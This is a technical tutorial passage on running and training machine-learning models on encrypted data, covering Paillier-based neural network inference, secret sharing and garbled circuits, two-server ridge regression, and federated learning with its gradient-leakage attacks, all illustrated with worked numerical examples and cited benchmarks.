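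If the system wrongly accepts one face in a thousand and the attacker uses twenty halving steps for each point, recovering a template of 128 numbers takes about 1,000 + 20 × 129 = 3,580 attempts. With exact cosine scores, it would take 128 attempts. A system that answers only yes or no and locks an account after ten failed attempts would usually stop the attacker before the first false match.

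## Running a neural network on an encrypted input

A neural network consists of layers of units. Each unit computes a score from the outputs of the previous layer, as a linear model does from its features, and then applies a non-linear function called an activation. Two common activations are the sigmoid and ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Without activations, multiple layers could compute only what a single layer can, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is still a weighted sum.

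The first layer's scores are easy to compute on Paillier ciphertexts, since each unit needs only an encrypted dot product. But the server has to apply the activation before it can start on the second layer, and Paillier can't compute the sigmoid or ReLU on ciphertexts because neither is a weighted sum. In logistic regression, the client could decrypt the score and apply the sigmoid itself because that was the last step. In a network, the server needs the result back in encrypted form, so the client, which holds the key, has to take part at every layer.

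### Sending each layer to the client

Barni, Orlandi and Piva (2006), in *A Privacy Preserving Protocol for Neural-Network-Based Computation*, described a protocol that could hide either the network's weights alone or its activation functions as well. It relied on general techniques for secure computation, which were slow. Orlandi, Piva and Barni (2007), in *Oblivious Neural Network Computing via Homomorphic Encryption*, did without these techniques and had the client compute the activations. With two colleagues, they then built a working version, described in *Enhancing Privacy in Remote Data Classification* (Piva, Orlandi and colleagues, 2008). A prediction runs as follows:

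1. The client makes a key pair, encrypts its features and sends them to the server.
2. The server computes an encrypted score for each unit in the first hidden layer and sends the scores to the client.
3. The client decrypts the scores, applies the activation to each, encrypts the results and sends them back.
4. The server uses these as the inputs to the next layer, and the two parties repeat steps 2 and 3 until they reach the output layer.
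5. The client decrypts the output scores and keeps the prediction.

A network with two hidden units can score the patient from the previous section, whose features are 1.5 and −0.4. The first hidden unit has the same weights and bias as the earlier linear model, so its score is 0.3. The second has weights −1 and 0.5 and a bias of 0.3, so its score is −1.4. The client decrypts both scores, applies the sigmoid and returns encryptions of 0.574 and 0.198. If the output unit has weights 2 and −3 and a bias of 0.1, its score is 2 × 0.574 − 3 × 0.198 + 0.1 = 0.654, which the client turns into a probability of 0.658.

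The exchange also keeps the fixed-point scale from growing, because the client re-encodes the activations at every layer. The network can therefore have any number of layers, though each requires a round trip between the parties.

### What the hidden scores reveal

The server sees only ciphertexts, so the features are as safe as with a linear model. The client, however, sees the score of every hidden unit, which matters because the main reason to run such a protocol is to keep the model secret. A client allowed to have the weights would do better to download them and run the network itself. One Paillier encryption with a 2,048-bit modulus takes millions of elementary multiplications, whereas a layer with 784 inputs and 128 units needs only about 100,000 on unencrypted numbers.

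One of the networks in the 2008 tests had 60 inputs, 12 hidden units and one output, and classified sonar echoes as coming from a metal cylinder or a rock. A client that saw all of its hidden scores could usually copy it with 61 queries. The attack that copies a linear model works on every hidden unit at once, so 61 well-chosen inputs determine all 732 weights and biases in the first layer. The client can then calculate the hidden outputs, and the final scores from the same queries give it more than enough equations for the remaining 13 parameters.

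A dishonest client can also read the weights of later layers directly. If it returns 1 for one hidden unit and 0 for all the others in step 3, the next score is that unit's weight plus the bias. Orlandi and colleagues paid particular attention to users who feed in fake data at any point in the protocol.

Piva and colleagues hide the sign of each hidden unit's score using the sigmoid's symmetry, σ(−a) = 1 − σ(a). The server flips the signs of about half the scores, chosen at random, before sending them. Suppose it sends an encrypted −0.3 in place of 0.3. The client returns an encryption of σ(−0.3) = 0.426, and the server subtracts this from 1 under encryption to get an encryption of σ(0.3) = 0.574. The client can't tell which scores were flipped, so it doesn't learn which units are active.

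The client still sees how large each score is. To obscure this, the server adds fake units with random weights, whose outputs it ignores, and shuffles the positions of all the hidden units before every run. The client learns only an upper bound on the number of real units and nothing about how they are connected.

A fake hidden unit adds as much overhead as a real one. Piva and colleagues measured this using two laptops on a local network, with a 1,024-bit key and a fixed-point scale of 10⁹. For their second neural network, which ranked applications to nursery schools, the table gives the data exchanged per prediction at three ratios of total to real hidden units.

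| Network | Inputs | Real hidden units | Outputs | Ratio 5 | Ratio 10 | Ratio 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonar | 60 | 12 | 1 | 153 kB | 256 kB | 579 kB |
| Nursery | 8 | 20 | 5 | 232 kB | 368 kB | 894 kB |

Each extra hidden unit added about 1.7 kilobytes, roughly three times the size of the two ciphertexts it requires. Running time also grew in proportion to the ratio, and Piva and colleagues considered a ratio of 10 reasonable. The client did more work than the server, because encrypting and decrypting are slower than raising ciphertexts to the power of short weights.

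A client that changes its input only slightly can easily match the values in one run with those in the next, because it sees their exact magnitudes. Piva and colleagues argue that the shuffle prevents this, but suppose the client repeats the example query with the first feature at 1.51 instead of 1.5. The magnitudes change from 0.3 and 1.4 to 0.308 and 1.41, so the client can pair them whatever order they arrive in. Dividing each change by 0.01 gives 0.8 and 1, the sizes of the two weights on that feature.

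Repeating this for every feature gives each unit's weights, though all of a unit's signs may be reversed. An adjustment in the next layer corrects for this because of the same symmetry of the sigmoid. The copy also includes the fake units, but they don't affect its output. For the sonar network, 61 queries would again recover the first layer.

### Letting the server see the signs

*2P-DNN* (Zhu and Lv, 2018) simplifies the exchange for networks that use ReLU. The client decrypts each score as before but replies only with an unencrypted "positive" or "negative". The server keeps the ciphertext if the score is positive and otherwise replaces it with an encrypted zero. The client therefore doesn't have to encrypt anything after the first message.

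Zhu and Lv tested the design on LeNet-5, a small network that recognises handwritten digits. Its first layers are convolutions, which apply the same small set of weights, called a filter, to every patch of the image. Depending on the number and size of the filters, the network classified 98.6% to 99.0% of encrypted test images correctly, compared with 99.0% to 99.3% of unencrypted ones. Zhu and Lv attribute the difference to rounding the weights. They give no running times.

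LeNet-5 also averages groups of neighbouring outputs, a step called average pooling. Zhu and Lv divide the encrypted sum by the size of the group, which works only when the sum is an exact multiple of that size. A server can avoid the division by keeping the sum and treating the group size as part of the fixed-point scale.

This design is less private than the earlier one for both the client and the server. The client sees every score with its sign and in its original position, so the 61-query attack on the sonar network would work here without any matching. The server learns the signs and knows the weights, so it can infer something about the image from each sign. With 32 filters of 3 × 3 pixels, the first layer produces 26 × 26 × 32 = 21,632 scores from a 784-pixel image, and the server could probably reconstruct a recognisable picture from that many signs. Sending the scores to the client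 would take about 11 megabytes with a 2,048-bit modulus.

Random sign flips would fix part of this, because ReLU(a) = a + ReLU(−a). The server could send either [a] or [−a], receive an encrypted ReLU of whichever it sent, and add [a] if it had flipped the sign. Neither party would then learn the sign. But the client would have to encrypt every result, which Zhu and Lv's design avoids.

Other researchers continued to have the client compute the activations. In *Private Facial Diagnosis as an Edge Service for Parkinson's DBS Treatment Valuation* (2021), small devices do this for a server that holds the encrypted sums. *Homomorphic WiSARDs* (2024), which covers training a different kind of network on encrypted data, describes this strategy as common and warns that the values revealed to a client could help it reconstruct the model.

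### Splitting each score into shares

The two parties can also compute ReLU without either seeing the score. *Secure Multilayer Perceptron Based On Homomorphic Encryption* does this with Paillier and two servers. An encrypted comparison produces an encrypted 1 if the score is positive and an encrypted 0 otherwise, and a blinded multiplication by the score then gives its ReLU. The comparisons require a lot of communication. If each takes 56 kilobytes in each direction, as in the earlier example with 30 features, a layer of 30 units needs about 1.7 megabytes each way, while sending the client 30 encrypted scores takes 15 kilobytes.

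It takes less computation to stop working on ciphertexts after each dot product. The server blinds the encrypted score by adding a random number to it, and the client decrypts the result. Suppose the modulus is 35, the score is 9 and the server adds 20. The client gets 29, and the server keeps −20, which is 15 modulo 35. These two numbers are called shares of the score because they add up to 44, which is 9 modulo 35. Neither share reveals the score on its own.

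The parties then feed their shares into a garbled circuit, the scrambled logic circuit that Bost and colleagues used for comparisons. The circuit adds the shares, applies ReLU, and subtracts a random number that the client chose beforehand. If the client chose 12, the server receives 9 − 12 = −3, which is 32 modulo 35. The server's 32 and the client's 12 are now shares of the activation, and neither party has seen the score or its sign.

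*Oblivious Neural Network Predictions via MiniONN transformations* (Liu, Juuti and colleagues, 2017) presents MiniONN, a system that uses garbled circuits in this way on existing networks without retraining them. Its circuit approximates the sigmoid with a series of straight-line segments. In a network that predicts the next word of a text, using more than 12 segments raised the prediction loss only from 4.74 to 4.76.

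### Preparing the multiplications in advance

The next layer has to multiply weights by activations that exist only as shares. The parties can do most of the computation for these multiplications before a query arrives by preparing multiplication triples. A triple consists of two random numbers, a and b, and their product c, each split into shares so that neither party knows any of the three.

Mohassel and Zhang (2017), in *SecureML*, used triples to train linear models and neural networks on two servers that do not collude. The data owners split their records between the servers, so neither server can read the data. The servers can prepare triples with any additively homomorphic scheme. With Paillier and a modulus of 35, it works like this:

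1. The first server picks 2 and 4 as its shares of a and b, and the second picks 3 and 2. So a = 5, b = 6 and c should be 30, though neither server knows this.
2. The first server encrypts its shares under its own key and sends [2] and [4].
3. The second server computes [2]² · [4]³, an encryption of 2 × 2 + 4 × 3 = 16. It adds a random 10 and returns [26].
4. The first server decrypts 26 and adds the product of its own shares, 2 × 4 = 8, to get 34 as its share of c.
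5. The second server takes the product of its own shares, 3 × 2 = 6, and subtracts the 10 it added. Its share of c is −4, which is 31 modulo 35.

The shares 34 and 31 add up to 65, which is 30 modulo 35.

Later, the servers want to multiply a weight of 7 by an activation of 4, both of which they hold as shares. They tell each other enough to calculate 7 − a = 2 and 4 − b = −2. These differences reveal nothing, because a and b are random and the servers use each triple only once. The product is

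(a + 2)(b − 2) = c − 2a + 2b − 4.

Each server computes its share of the right-hand side from its shares of a, b and c, and one of them subtracts the 4. The first server gets 34 − 4 + 8 − 4 = 34 and the second gets 31 − 6 + 4 = 29. These add up to 63, which modulo 35 is 28, the product of 7 and 4. The servers encrypt nothing at this stage, so slow Paillier arithmetic does not delay the answer.

MiniONN needs only a simpler version because its server knows the weights. The server can multiply the weights by its own share of the activations itself. The client's shares are random numbers that the client chose in advance, so the two parties can compute the weighted sums of these numbers before the client has a query. Each party ends up with one share of each result.

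### Why later systems moved to lattice-based encryption

Liu and colleagues prepared these sums with lattice-based encryption, a family of homomorphic schemes whose security rests on a different kind of mathematical problem from Paillier's. Their scheme packs 4,096 numbers into one ciphertext and multiplies each by a different factor in a single operation. A Paillier plaintext can also hold several numbers, but raising the ciphertext to a power multiplies them all by the same factor, which makes packing much less useful for dot products.

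The table compares the preparation for one layer with 784 inputs and 128 units, as Liu and colleagues count it.

| Operation | SecureML, one number per ciphertext | MiniONN, 4,096 numbers per ciphertext |
|---|---|---|
| Encryptions | 784 | 25 |
| Multiplications | 100,352 | 25 |
| Ciphertexts sent | 912 | 50 |
| Decryptions | 128 | 25 |

For a whole network with two hidden layers, preparation time fell from 4.7 seconds to 0.9. The time from query to answer fell only slightly, from 0.18 seconds to 0.14, because neither system does its encryption at that stage. Gazelle, a 2018 system, also used lattice-based encryption for its linear layers.

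Lattice-based schemes can also multiply two ciphertexts, so the server can work without the client until the end. In *Crypto-Nets*, Xie, Bilenko and colleagues (2014) criticised Orlandi and colleagues' protocol for its delays, the work it gives the client and the information it leaks about the model. They proposed replacing each activation with a polynomial, which the server can compute using only additions and multiplications. They proved that the resulting networks can approximate any network with continuous activations as closely as desired on a bounded range of inputs.

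Deeper networks are harder to run on encrypted inputs. If each layer uses a polynomial of degree d, a network with l layers is a polynomial of degree d^l. Squaring in each layer gives degree 8 after three layers and 1,024 after ten. Lattice-based ciphertexts contain random noise that grows quickly with each multiplication, and too much noise makes them impossible to decrypt.

CryptoNets, a 2016 system that used squaring as its activation, took almost 300 seconds and 372 megabytes to classify a handwritten digit. MiniONN ran the same network in 1.3 seconds with 48 megabytes, including preparation. But if one client has thousands of images to classify, CryptoNets can process them together and handle about six times as many per hour as MiniONN.

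### Encrypted inference in 2026

Current systems can use a slow step called bootstrapping to remove the accumulated noise without decrypting. In the lattice-based scheme TFHE, this step can also compute the activation. *The Beginner's Textbook for Fully Homomorphic Encryption* (2025) explains that doing so after every unit lets a network of any depth run without the client's help.

Most systems that run machine learning on encrypted data use CKKS, a lattice-based scheme for approximate arithmetic on long lists of numbers. Google's HEIR compiler can turn a trained model into a program that runs on CKKS ciphertexts. *Updates on HEIR, the homomorphic encryption compiler project* (Kun, 2026) gives times for four small models on a single processor thread. A three-layer network that detects credit card fraud takes 2 seconds, about 4,000 times as long as without encryption. It is small enough to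 need only one ciphertext and no bootstrapping. A detector of unusual network traffic takes 30 seconds, a recommendation model 5 minutes, and a ten-layer network that recognises a spoken trigger word 20 minutes. These three need 60 to 90 gigabytes of memory.

Encrypted models run much faster on graphics processors. Kun's colleagues ran the recommendation model on one in about half a second, about 50 times as long as the unencrypted model takes on an ordinary processor. Kun's figures exclude network delays and the keys that each user must generate and upload once.

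Language models are much harder to run on encrypted inputs. *Private LLM Inference with Homomorphic Encryption* (Lim, Agrawal and El Abbadi, 2026) describes existing systems as "far from practical deployment". The models have many layers, and the server has to approximate several of their non-linear functions with polynomials that use up the noise budget, so bootstrapping often takes most of the time. Running the model on the user's own device avoids these problems, but the device needs the weights and enough computing power. Several companies instead use secure enclaves, sealed areas of a processor that decrypt the data internally, so users have to trust the hardware. Protocols that combine encryption with shares are another option, but they exchange a great deal of data.

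Leaving the client out of the computation does not always protect the model either. Some owners encrypt their model and pay an outside company to run it. Sperling and Kulkarni (2025) found in *SONNI* that a dishonest company could pass the model's parameters to a client without anyone being able to detect it.

Paillier can't compute activations, so here it can only compute the linear layers of an interactive protocol or prepare products for one. It is still practical for small networks. With the layer-by-layer protocol and a 2,048-bit modulus, the fraud detector would need 468 ciphertexts, or about 240 kilobytes, and no bootstrapping or large memory. But the client would see the scores of all 192 hidden units. Hiding them would require secret shares and garbled circuits, and a system that uses those needs far fewer ciphertexts to prepare its linear layers with a lattice-based scheme than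 with Paillier.

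## Fitting a ridge regression with two servers that do not collude

Training a linear regression model means computing on many people's records at once, and nearly all of that computation is addition. Nikolaenko, Weinsberg and colleagues (2013) used this in *Privacy-Preserving Ridge Regression on Hundreds of Millions of Records* to fit a model to records that no server sees unencrypted.

Each person i has a list of d features, x_i, and a number y_i that the model should predict. Ridge regression finds the coefficients β that minimise

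Σ (y_i − β·x_i)² + ρ(β₁² + … + β_d²).

The first part adds up the squared prediction errors. The second part penalises large coefficients, which makes the model less likely to fit accidents in the data, and the positive number ρ sets the strength of the penalty. At the minimum, the slope is zero in every direction, which gives a system of linear equations:

Aβ = b, where A = Σ x_i x_iᵀ + ρI and b = Σ y_i x_i.

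Here x_i x_iᵀ is the d-by-d table of products of each pair of features in a person's record, and I is a table with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. With 20 features, A has 400 entries and b has 20, no matter how many people take part.

Each product in these sums uses numbers from a single record, so each person can compute the products before encrypting them. Only additions remain, and a single pass over the ciphertexts gives encryptions of A and b. This does not work if a hospital holds the features and an insurer holds y, because they would have to multiply numbers that neither may show the other.

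### The protocol

One server, the aggregator, collects the ciphertexts and learns the coefficients. The other is the key holder, which makes the Paillier keys and publishes the public key. In the more efficient of the paper's two protocols, they proceed as follows:

1. Each person computes x_i x_iᵀ and y_i x_i, encrypts the entries, sends them to the aggregator and can then go offline.
2. The aggregator adds up the contributions under encryption and adds ρ to the diagonal of A.
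3. It blinds every total with a random number and sends the results to the key holder.
4. The key holder decrypts the blinded totals.
5. The two servers run a garbled circuit that removes the blinding, solves Aβ = b and gives β to the aggregator.

Suppose Ann has x = 1 and y = 2, Ben has x = 2 and y = 5, the penalty ρ is 1 and the modulus is 35. Ann sends [1] and [2], the encryptions of her x² and xy, and Ben sends [4] and [10]. The aggregator adds the encrypted values, and adds ρ to the x² total, to get [6] and [12]. It blinds these by adding 20 and 30, so the key holder decrypts 26 and 7, since 42 is 7 modulo 35. The circuit subtracts the blinding values to get 26 − 20 = 6 and 7 − 30 = −23, which is 12 modulo 35. The coefficient is 12/6 = 2. Without the penalty it would be 12/5 = 2.4.

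### Solving the equations in a garbled circuit

This is the same kind of scrambled logic circuit that MiniONN uses for ReLU. A random key stands for each possible bit on each wire, and the key holder encrypts each gate's table under those keys.

An OR gate, for example, has a table of four rows, one for each pair of input bits. Each row contains the key for the correct output bit, encrypted under the two input keys. The aggregator has only one key per wire, so it can decrypt only one row.

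The key holder builds the circuit, so it knows which key stands for which bit and can send the keys for the blinded totals directly. The aggregator gets the keys for its own random numbers by oblivious transfer, which lets it take one of two keys for each bit without the key holder learning which one.

The circuit needs only one division when there is a single feature. When there are more, it uses Cholesky decomposition to factor A into a triangular matrix and its transpose, then solves for the coefficients one at a time. For 20 features, this takes about 1,700 multiplications, 230 divisions and 20 square roots. Paillier can only compute weighted sums of encrypted numbers, so it can't divide by an encrypted number or take its square root, and each result feeds into the next step.

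Cholesky decomposition performs the same steps whatever the numbers are, and a positive ρ ensures that it never divides by zero. Gaussian elimination would also solve the system, but which row it uses next depends on the numbers. The aggregator cannot see them, so its circuit would have to carry out every possible choice.

### How the cost grows

Nikolaenko and colleagues used a 1,024-bit modulus and ran both servers on one 1.9 GHz machine, each on a single processor. They packed 15 to 30 numbers into each ciphertext, which works well here because adding two ciphertexts adds all the packed numbers at once.

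The pass over the data took about 0.75 microseconds per person for each entry of A and b. With 20 features, that came to 52 minutes for 10 million people and 8.75 hours for 100 million. Doing the additions in a garbled circuit as well would have taken more than three days for 10 million. These times exclude the encryption that people do on their own devices and the upload, which at about 5 kilobytes per person would be half a terabyte for 100 million people.

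The time for the circuit grows with the cube of the number of features and the square of the number of bits used for each number, but does not depend on the number of people. The researchers tried the system on 24 real data sets from a public repository, each time using enough bits to keep the relative error in the minimised sum near one in 100,000. The table gives the circuit's time and size for six of them.

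| Data set | Records | Features | Bits | Data exchanged | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Challenger | 23 | 2 | 13 | 2 MB | 2 s |
| Forest fires | 517 | 12 | 23 | 83 MB | 46 s |
| White wine quality | 4,898 | 11 | 23 | 69 MB | 45 s |
| Insurance | 9,822 | 14 | 21 | 102 MB | 55 s |
| Automobile | 205 | 14 | 31 | 189 MB | 100 s |
| Communities | 1,994 | 20 | 21 | 234 MB | 122 s |

The insurance data has 48 times as many records as the automobile data and the same number of features, but took about half as long because it needed fewer bits. The slowest of the 24 took just over five minutes. The encrypted additions took longer than the circuit only when there were more than several hundred thousand people.

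A large number of features is a bigger problem than a large number of people. A circuit for 20 features and 24-bit numbers takes 270 megabytes, so one for 100 features would take about 34 gigabytes. *Privacy-Preserving Distributed Linear Regression on High-Dimensional Data* replaces Cholesky decomposition with conjugate gradient descent, an iterative method, and reports fitting a million records with 100 features in under an hour.

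If the data owners are hospitals rather than individuals, the encrypted pass takes very little computation, because each hospital can add up its own records before encrypting. Ten hospitals then send ten contributions, however many patients they have. *One-Shot Federated Ridge Regression* (Alsulaimawi, 2026) proposes the same single exchange without homomorphic encryption and proves that it gives exactly the coefficients of a model fitted to the pooled data. In the basic version, however, each hospital's sums are visible to the server.

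### What each server can learn

The key holder sees only blinded totals and never receives β. But its private key can decrypt every person's contribution, so people must send their ciphertexts to the aggregator over a connection that the key holder cannot tap.

A dishonest key holder could supply a circuit that computes the wrong coefficients. The aggregator can catch this by computing an encryption of Aβ − b, which should be close to zero. For Ann and Ben, the correct β gives 6 × 2 − 12 = 0, whereas a false answer of 3 would give 6 × 3 − 12 = 6. The aggregator multiplies each encrypted entry by one secret random number, adds another, and asks the key holder to decrypt the result. The key holder doesn't know the random numbers, so it has almost no chance of passing off a large value as a small one.

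The aggregator learns only β if it follows the protocol, but it has an easy way to cheat. It can throw away every contribution except one and run the rest of the protocol as usual. The coefficients are then

β = y·x/(‖x‖² + ρ),

where ‖x‖² is the sum of the squared features. Each coefficient is that person's feature multiplied by the same number. Models normally include a constant feature of 1, which gives the multiplier away. If the coefficients are 0.02 for the constant and 0.8 for age, the person is 40. The aggregator can then work out y as well.

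Nikolaenko and colleagues outline a defence in which each person attaches an authentication code that the key holder can check, and the aggregator proves in zero knowledge that its totals include everyone on an approved list. The key holder then has to process data for every person, not just the totals. It also has to know that the people on the list are real, because an aggregator that invented all but one of them could subtract the invented data from the totals to isolate the real person's data. The researchers did not implement these checks, and their timings assume honest-but-curious servers.

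If the two servers collude, they can read individual records, not just A and b. Nikolaenko and colleagues recommend long-lived keys so that new people can join later. With such keys, a company that kept the ciphertexts could read them all if it bought the key holder years after the computation. The aggregator could prevent this by deleting the individual ciphertexts once it has added them together, but nobody outside can check that it has done so.

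Every two-server protocol of this kind must assume that the servers do not collude. *Silent Guardians* (2026), which concerns decision trees, calls this assumption inherent, because two servers that can jointly compute on the data can also jointly reconstruct it. In that system the servers do not interact, which reduces the opportunity for collusion, but ridge regression with a garbled circuit requires them to exchange hundreds of megabytes. *P²RAG* (2026), a system for searching private documents, repeats the usual reasons for trusting the servers not to collude: the law may forbid it, or the operators may have conflicting interests. Neither reason would apply to two departments of one company, so the operators need to be chosen carefully.

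Organisations now run such services. In the Distributed Aggregation Protocol, a phone or browser splits each measurement into two secret shares and sends them to different servers. The protocol doesn't use Paillier encryption, but it also relies on the servers not colluding. Divvi Up's *Production Multi-Party Computation Is Here* describes the protocol in production use, after decades in which real deployments of secure computation were "vanishingly rare". Patton, Pitman and colleagues were still revising the draft standard, *Distributed Aggregation Protocol for Privacy Preserving Measurement* (2026), in October 2026.

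A third option is to divide the private key. *Fully Homomorphic Encryption for Statistical Modeling* (Narasimhan, 2026) gives each hospital a share of a lattice-based key, and every hospital must be online and cooperate for each decryption. That is feasible for three hospitals but not for 100 million people who have sent their data and gone offline.

### What the coefficients reveal

Even if both servers follow the protocol exactly, the aggregator receives β and may publish it. A single set of coefficients fitted to many people reveals little about who they were. In *Reconstruction Attacks on Machine Unlearning*, Bertran, Tang and colleagues (2024) tried to detect whether particular people were in the training data of a ridge regression on incomes, and did barely better than guessing.

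Coefficients can still help someone infer a sensitive feature from the others. Fredrikson, Lantz and colleagues (2014), in *Privacy in Pharmacogenetics*, studied a linear model that predicts a patient's dose of warfarin, a blood thinner, from age, height, genes and other features. They used the model to predict a genetic marker from a patient's known dose and background with up to 58% accuracy, compared with 36% without the model. The attack was only about 4% more accurate for patients in the training data than for others. Most of the risk therefore comes from the relationship between genes and dose, so patients cannot avoid it by withholding their data.

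Refitting is much more dangerous for contributors. Nikolaenko and colleagues let the aggregator update the model when new people join, but explicitly exclude from their guarantee what a series of models reveals. If one person joins, the old and new coefficients satisfy

A_old (β_new − β_old) = (y − β_new·x) x.

The right-hand side is the newcomer's feature list multiplied by a single number, the prediction error. Suppose A_old has 10 and 30 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, the first feature is the constant 1, and both coefficients rise by 0.2. The left-hand side is then (2, 6), so the prediction error is 2 and the newcomer's other feature is 6/2 = 3.

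The aggregator has A only in encrypted form, but Bertran and colleagues showed that an attacker can estimate it from public data about similar people. They removed one person's record at a time from the training data of linear models and reconstructed the deleted records almost perfectly. It is much safer for the aggregator to wait for a thousand newcomers before refitting, because it then reveals only a weighted sum of their features.

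Differential privacy offers a stronger guarantee. It adds enough noise to limit how much any one person's data can change the probability of each possible result, and a smaller ε means a stricter limit. *Refined Differentially Private Linear Regression via Extension of a Free Lunch Result* (2026) adds the noise to sums such as Σx² and Σxy, the same quantities that Paillier adds up here. Nikolaenko and colleagues suggest adding the noise inside the circuit, because an aggregator that knew the noise could correct for it.

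In the warfarin study, the noise protected the genetic marker when ε was 1 or less. But in simulated trials, models with ε up to 5 raised the risk of death and other serious harm by as much as 26% compared with giving everyone the same starting dose. Those models were trained on 2,644 patients. Noise added to a sum does not have to grow with the number of people, so it would distort a model fitted to millions far less.

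### Doing without the garbled circuit

Joye (2017) called the garbled circuit the main bottleneck of the 2013 system and presented a version that uses only homomorphic encryption. One way to do this is to blind A by multiplication as well as addition. The aggregator picks a random invertible matrix R and a random list r, and computes encryptions of AR and b + Ar. It can do this because their entries are weighted sums of encrypted entries, with weights it knows. The key holder decrypts them, solves the blinded system and returns the solution w. The aggregator then computes β = Rw − r.

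For Ann and Ben, A = 6 and b = 12. With R = 3 and r = 4, the key holder sees 6 × 3 = 18 and 12 + 6 × 4 = 36, which is 1 modulo 35. It solves 18w ≡ 1 (mod 35) and gets w = 2. The aggregator then computes 3 × 2 − 4 = 2, the same coefficient as before.

Coefficients are usually fractions, and modular arithmetic represents a fraction by a whole number. Modulo 35, for example, 12 represents 1/3, because 3 × 12 leaves remainder 1. The aggregator can recover the fraction only if the modulus is large enough for its numerator and denominator, which both get longer with every feature. For ten million records with three decimal places, the modulus must be about 1,800 bits for 20 features and about 3,600 bits for 40. With 20 features and a 2,048-bit modulus, the aggregator sends 420 ciphertexts, or about 215 kilobytes, instead of receiving a 270-megabyte circuit.

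Ridge regression is unusually easy because its solution comes from one set of linear equations. Other convex optimisation problems, in which any local minimum is also the global one, generally need repeated steps. Narasimhan reviews two attempts to solve them with Paillier. Lu and Zhu (2018) encrypted the gradients that participants exchange in an existing distributed algorithm, a result Narasimhan describes as limited because Paillier can only add encrypted numbers. Alexandru and colleagues (2017) had a cloud server minimise a quadratic function subject to constraints. Their protocol includes a separate exchange for comparing encrypted numbers, which it needs to work out which constraints matter at each step.

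Most of the later work in Narasimhan's review uses CKKS. One example is a 2021 system in which the cloud fits a lasso regression, which is related to ridge regression but sets some coefficients to exactly zero. Narasimhan's own R package for encrypted statistics, homomorpheR, supported only additive encryption when it began in 2015. The current version uses lattice-based schemes and keeps the Paillier code for existing users, but that code is no longer being developed.

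## Summing encrypted gradients from many data owners

Ridge regression needs each person's data only once, because its coefficients are the solution of one set of linear equations. Neural networks have no such formula, so training starts from random parameters and improves them in many small steps. Each step needs a new gradient, which lists how the error changes with each parameter. The gradient for a set of records is the sum of the gradients for the individual records, so several data owners can each encrypt a gradient and let a server add them.

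Federated learning trains a shared model on data that stays with its owners. Daly, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Toward provably private learning from federated data*, list some of its uses since 2016, including next-word prediction on Android phones, speech recognition in Apple's Siri, and models that groups of hospitals or banks train together. In the basic version, each round has three steps:

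1. A server sends the current parameters to the data owners.
2. Each owner computes the gradient on its own records and sends it to the server.
3. The server averages the gradients, multiplies the average by a small number called the learning rate, and subtracts the result from the parameters.

Owners often take several such steps locally and then send the total change in their parameters, known as an update. All owners must hold the same features, such as the same measurements for different patients. Organisations that hold different features of the same people need other protocols, which a later section covers.

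### How gradients reveal the data

In the basic version, the server sees every gradient. In 2015, Reza Shokri and Vitaly Shmatikov proposed a system in which participants send the server only some of their gradients. In *Privacy-Preserving Deep Learning via Additively Homomorphic Encryption* (2017), Phong, Aono and colleagues pointed out that even these gradients can reveal the participants' data to an honest-but-curious server.

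A single neuron computes the score s = w₁x₁ + … + w_d x_d + b. If E is the error on one record, the chain rule gives

∂E/∂w_k = ∂E/∂s · x_k and ∂E/∂b = ∂E/∂s.

Dividing the weight gradient by the bias gradient leaves x_k, the input itself. Suppose the gradients for a neuron's two weights are −0.06 and −0.21, and the gradient for its bias is −0.3. The inputs are −0.06/−0.3 = 0.2 and −0.21/−0.3 = 0.7. Multiplying all the gradients by a learning rate does not hide the inputs, because the factor cancels. In a larger network, the division works for any first-layer unit whose bias gradient is not zero, so the server needs the gradients of only one such unit.

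Owners usually compute a gradient on a batch of records. Diana, Xu and colleagues (2026) explain in *No More Guessing* that the same division then gives a weighted mix of the inputs. If a second record has inputs (0.6, 0.1) and a bias gradient of −0.1, the weight gradients sum to −0.12 and −0.22, and the bias gradients sum to −0.4. Dividing the weight totals by the bias total gives (0.3, 0.55), which is three parts of the first record to one part of the second.

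In 2019, Ligeng Zhu and colleagues introduced a more general attack called gradient inversion. The attacker makes up a record, computes the gradient it produces, and adjusts the record until this gradient matches the real one. *A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning* (2026) reviews later improvements. Attackers have used generative models to make the reconstructions more realistic, recovered records from large batches, combined gradients from several rounds, and extracted private text from the gradients of language models.

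These attacks often fail under realistic conditions. Valadi, Beerens and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*, tested five modern image networks at full resolution. They made the attacker's task easy by computing each gradient on a single image and revealing its label. The attack recovered an image with any recognisable structure from only one network. However, their attacker was honest-but-curious and had no generative model trained on similar images.

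A cheating server can do far more, because it chooses the parameters it sends to the owners. In Diana and colleagues' attack, the server gives several first-layer units the same weights but different biases, so each unit responds only to records whose weighted sum exceeds a different threshold. By comparing two units, the server isolates the records between their thresholds. It narrows this gap over several rounds until an algebraic test confirms that only one record is left, then recovers that record exactly. The attack works on large batches of tabular data, where an attacker could not otherwise tell a correct reconstruction from a wrong one. Valadi and colleagues note that owners can detect such manipulation by inspecting the model, but Diana and colleagues assume that owners use whatever parameters they receive.

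The risk has already affected a project in which two Swedish healthcare providers used federated learning to predict which heart-failure patients would return to hospital. According to Valadi and colleagues, Sweden's privacy regulator found that the model's weights might expose patient data, and the project was not extended. The model used tables of patient data, so the reassuring results for image networks may not apply to it.

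### Giving every participant the private key

Phong and colleagues prevent the server from seeing any gradient. The participants share one private key, and the server stores the model's parameters in encrypted form. Each participant repeats the following steps:

1. It downloads the encrypted parameters and decrypts them.
2. It computes the gradient on some of its own records.
3. It multiplies the gradient by minus the learning rate, encrypts the result and uploads it.
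4. The server adds this to the stored parameters under encryption.

Suppose the stored bias is 0.5, the learning rate is 0.1 and the bias gradient is −0.3. The participant uploads [0.03] and the server's ciphertext becomes [0.53]. Participants can work at their own pace because the server adds each contribution when it arrives.

The server only adds encrypted gradients, so any additively homomorphic scheme works. Phong and colleagues describe one version with Paillier and one with lattice-based encryption. The Paillier version uses a 3,072-bit modulus and packs 65 gradients into each ciphertext. Each gradient takes 32 bits, plus 15 spare bits for sums to grow. Participants send about 2.9 times as much data as they would without encryption.

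The experiments used the lattice version to train a network with 109,386 parameters to recognise handwritten digits. The network had 784 inputs, hidden layers of 128 and 64 units, and ten outputs, and it classified about 97% of the test images correctly. Encryption multiplied the traffic by about 2.5. It doesn't reduce accuracy here, because the participants compute the same gradients as in ordinary training and the server adds them exactly, apart from rounding in the fixed-point encoding.

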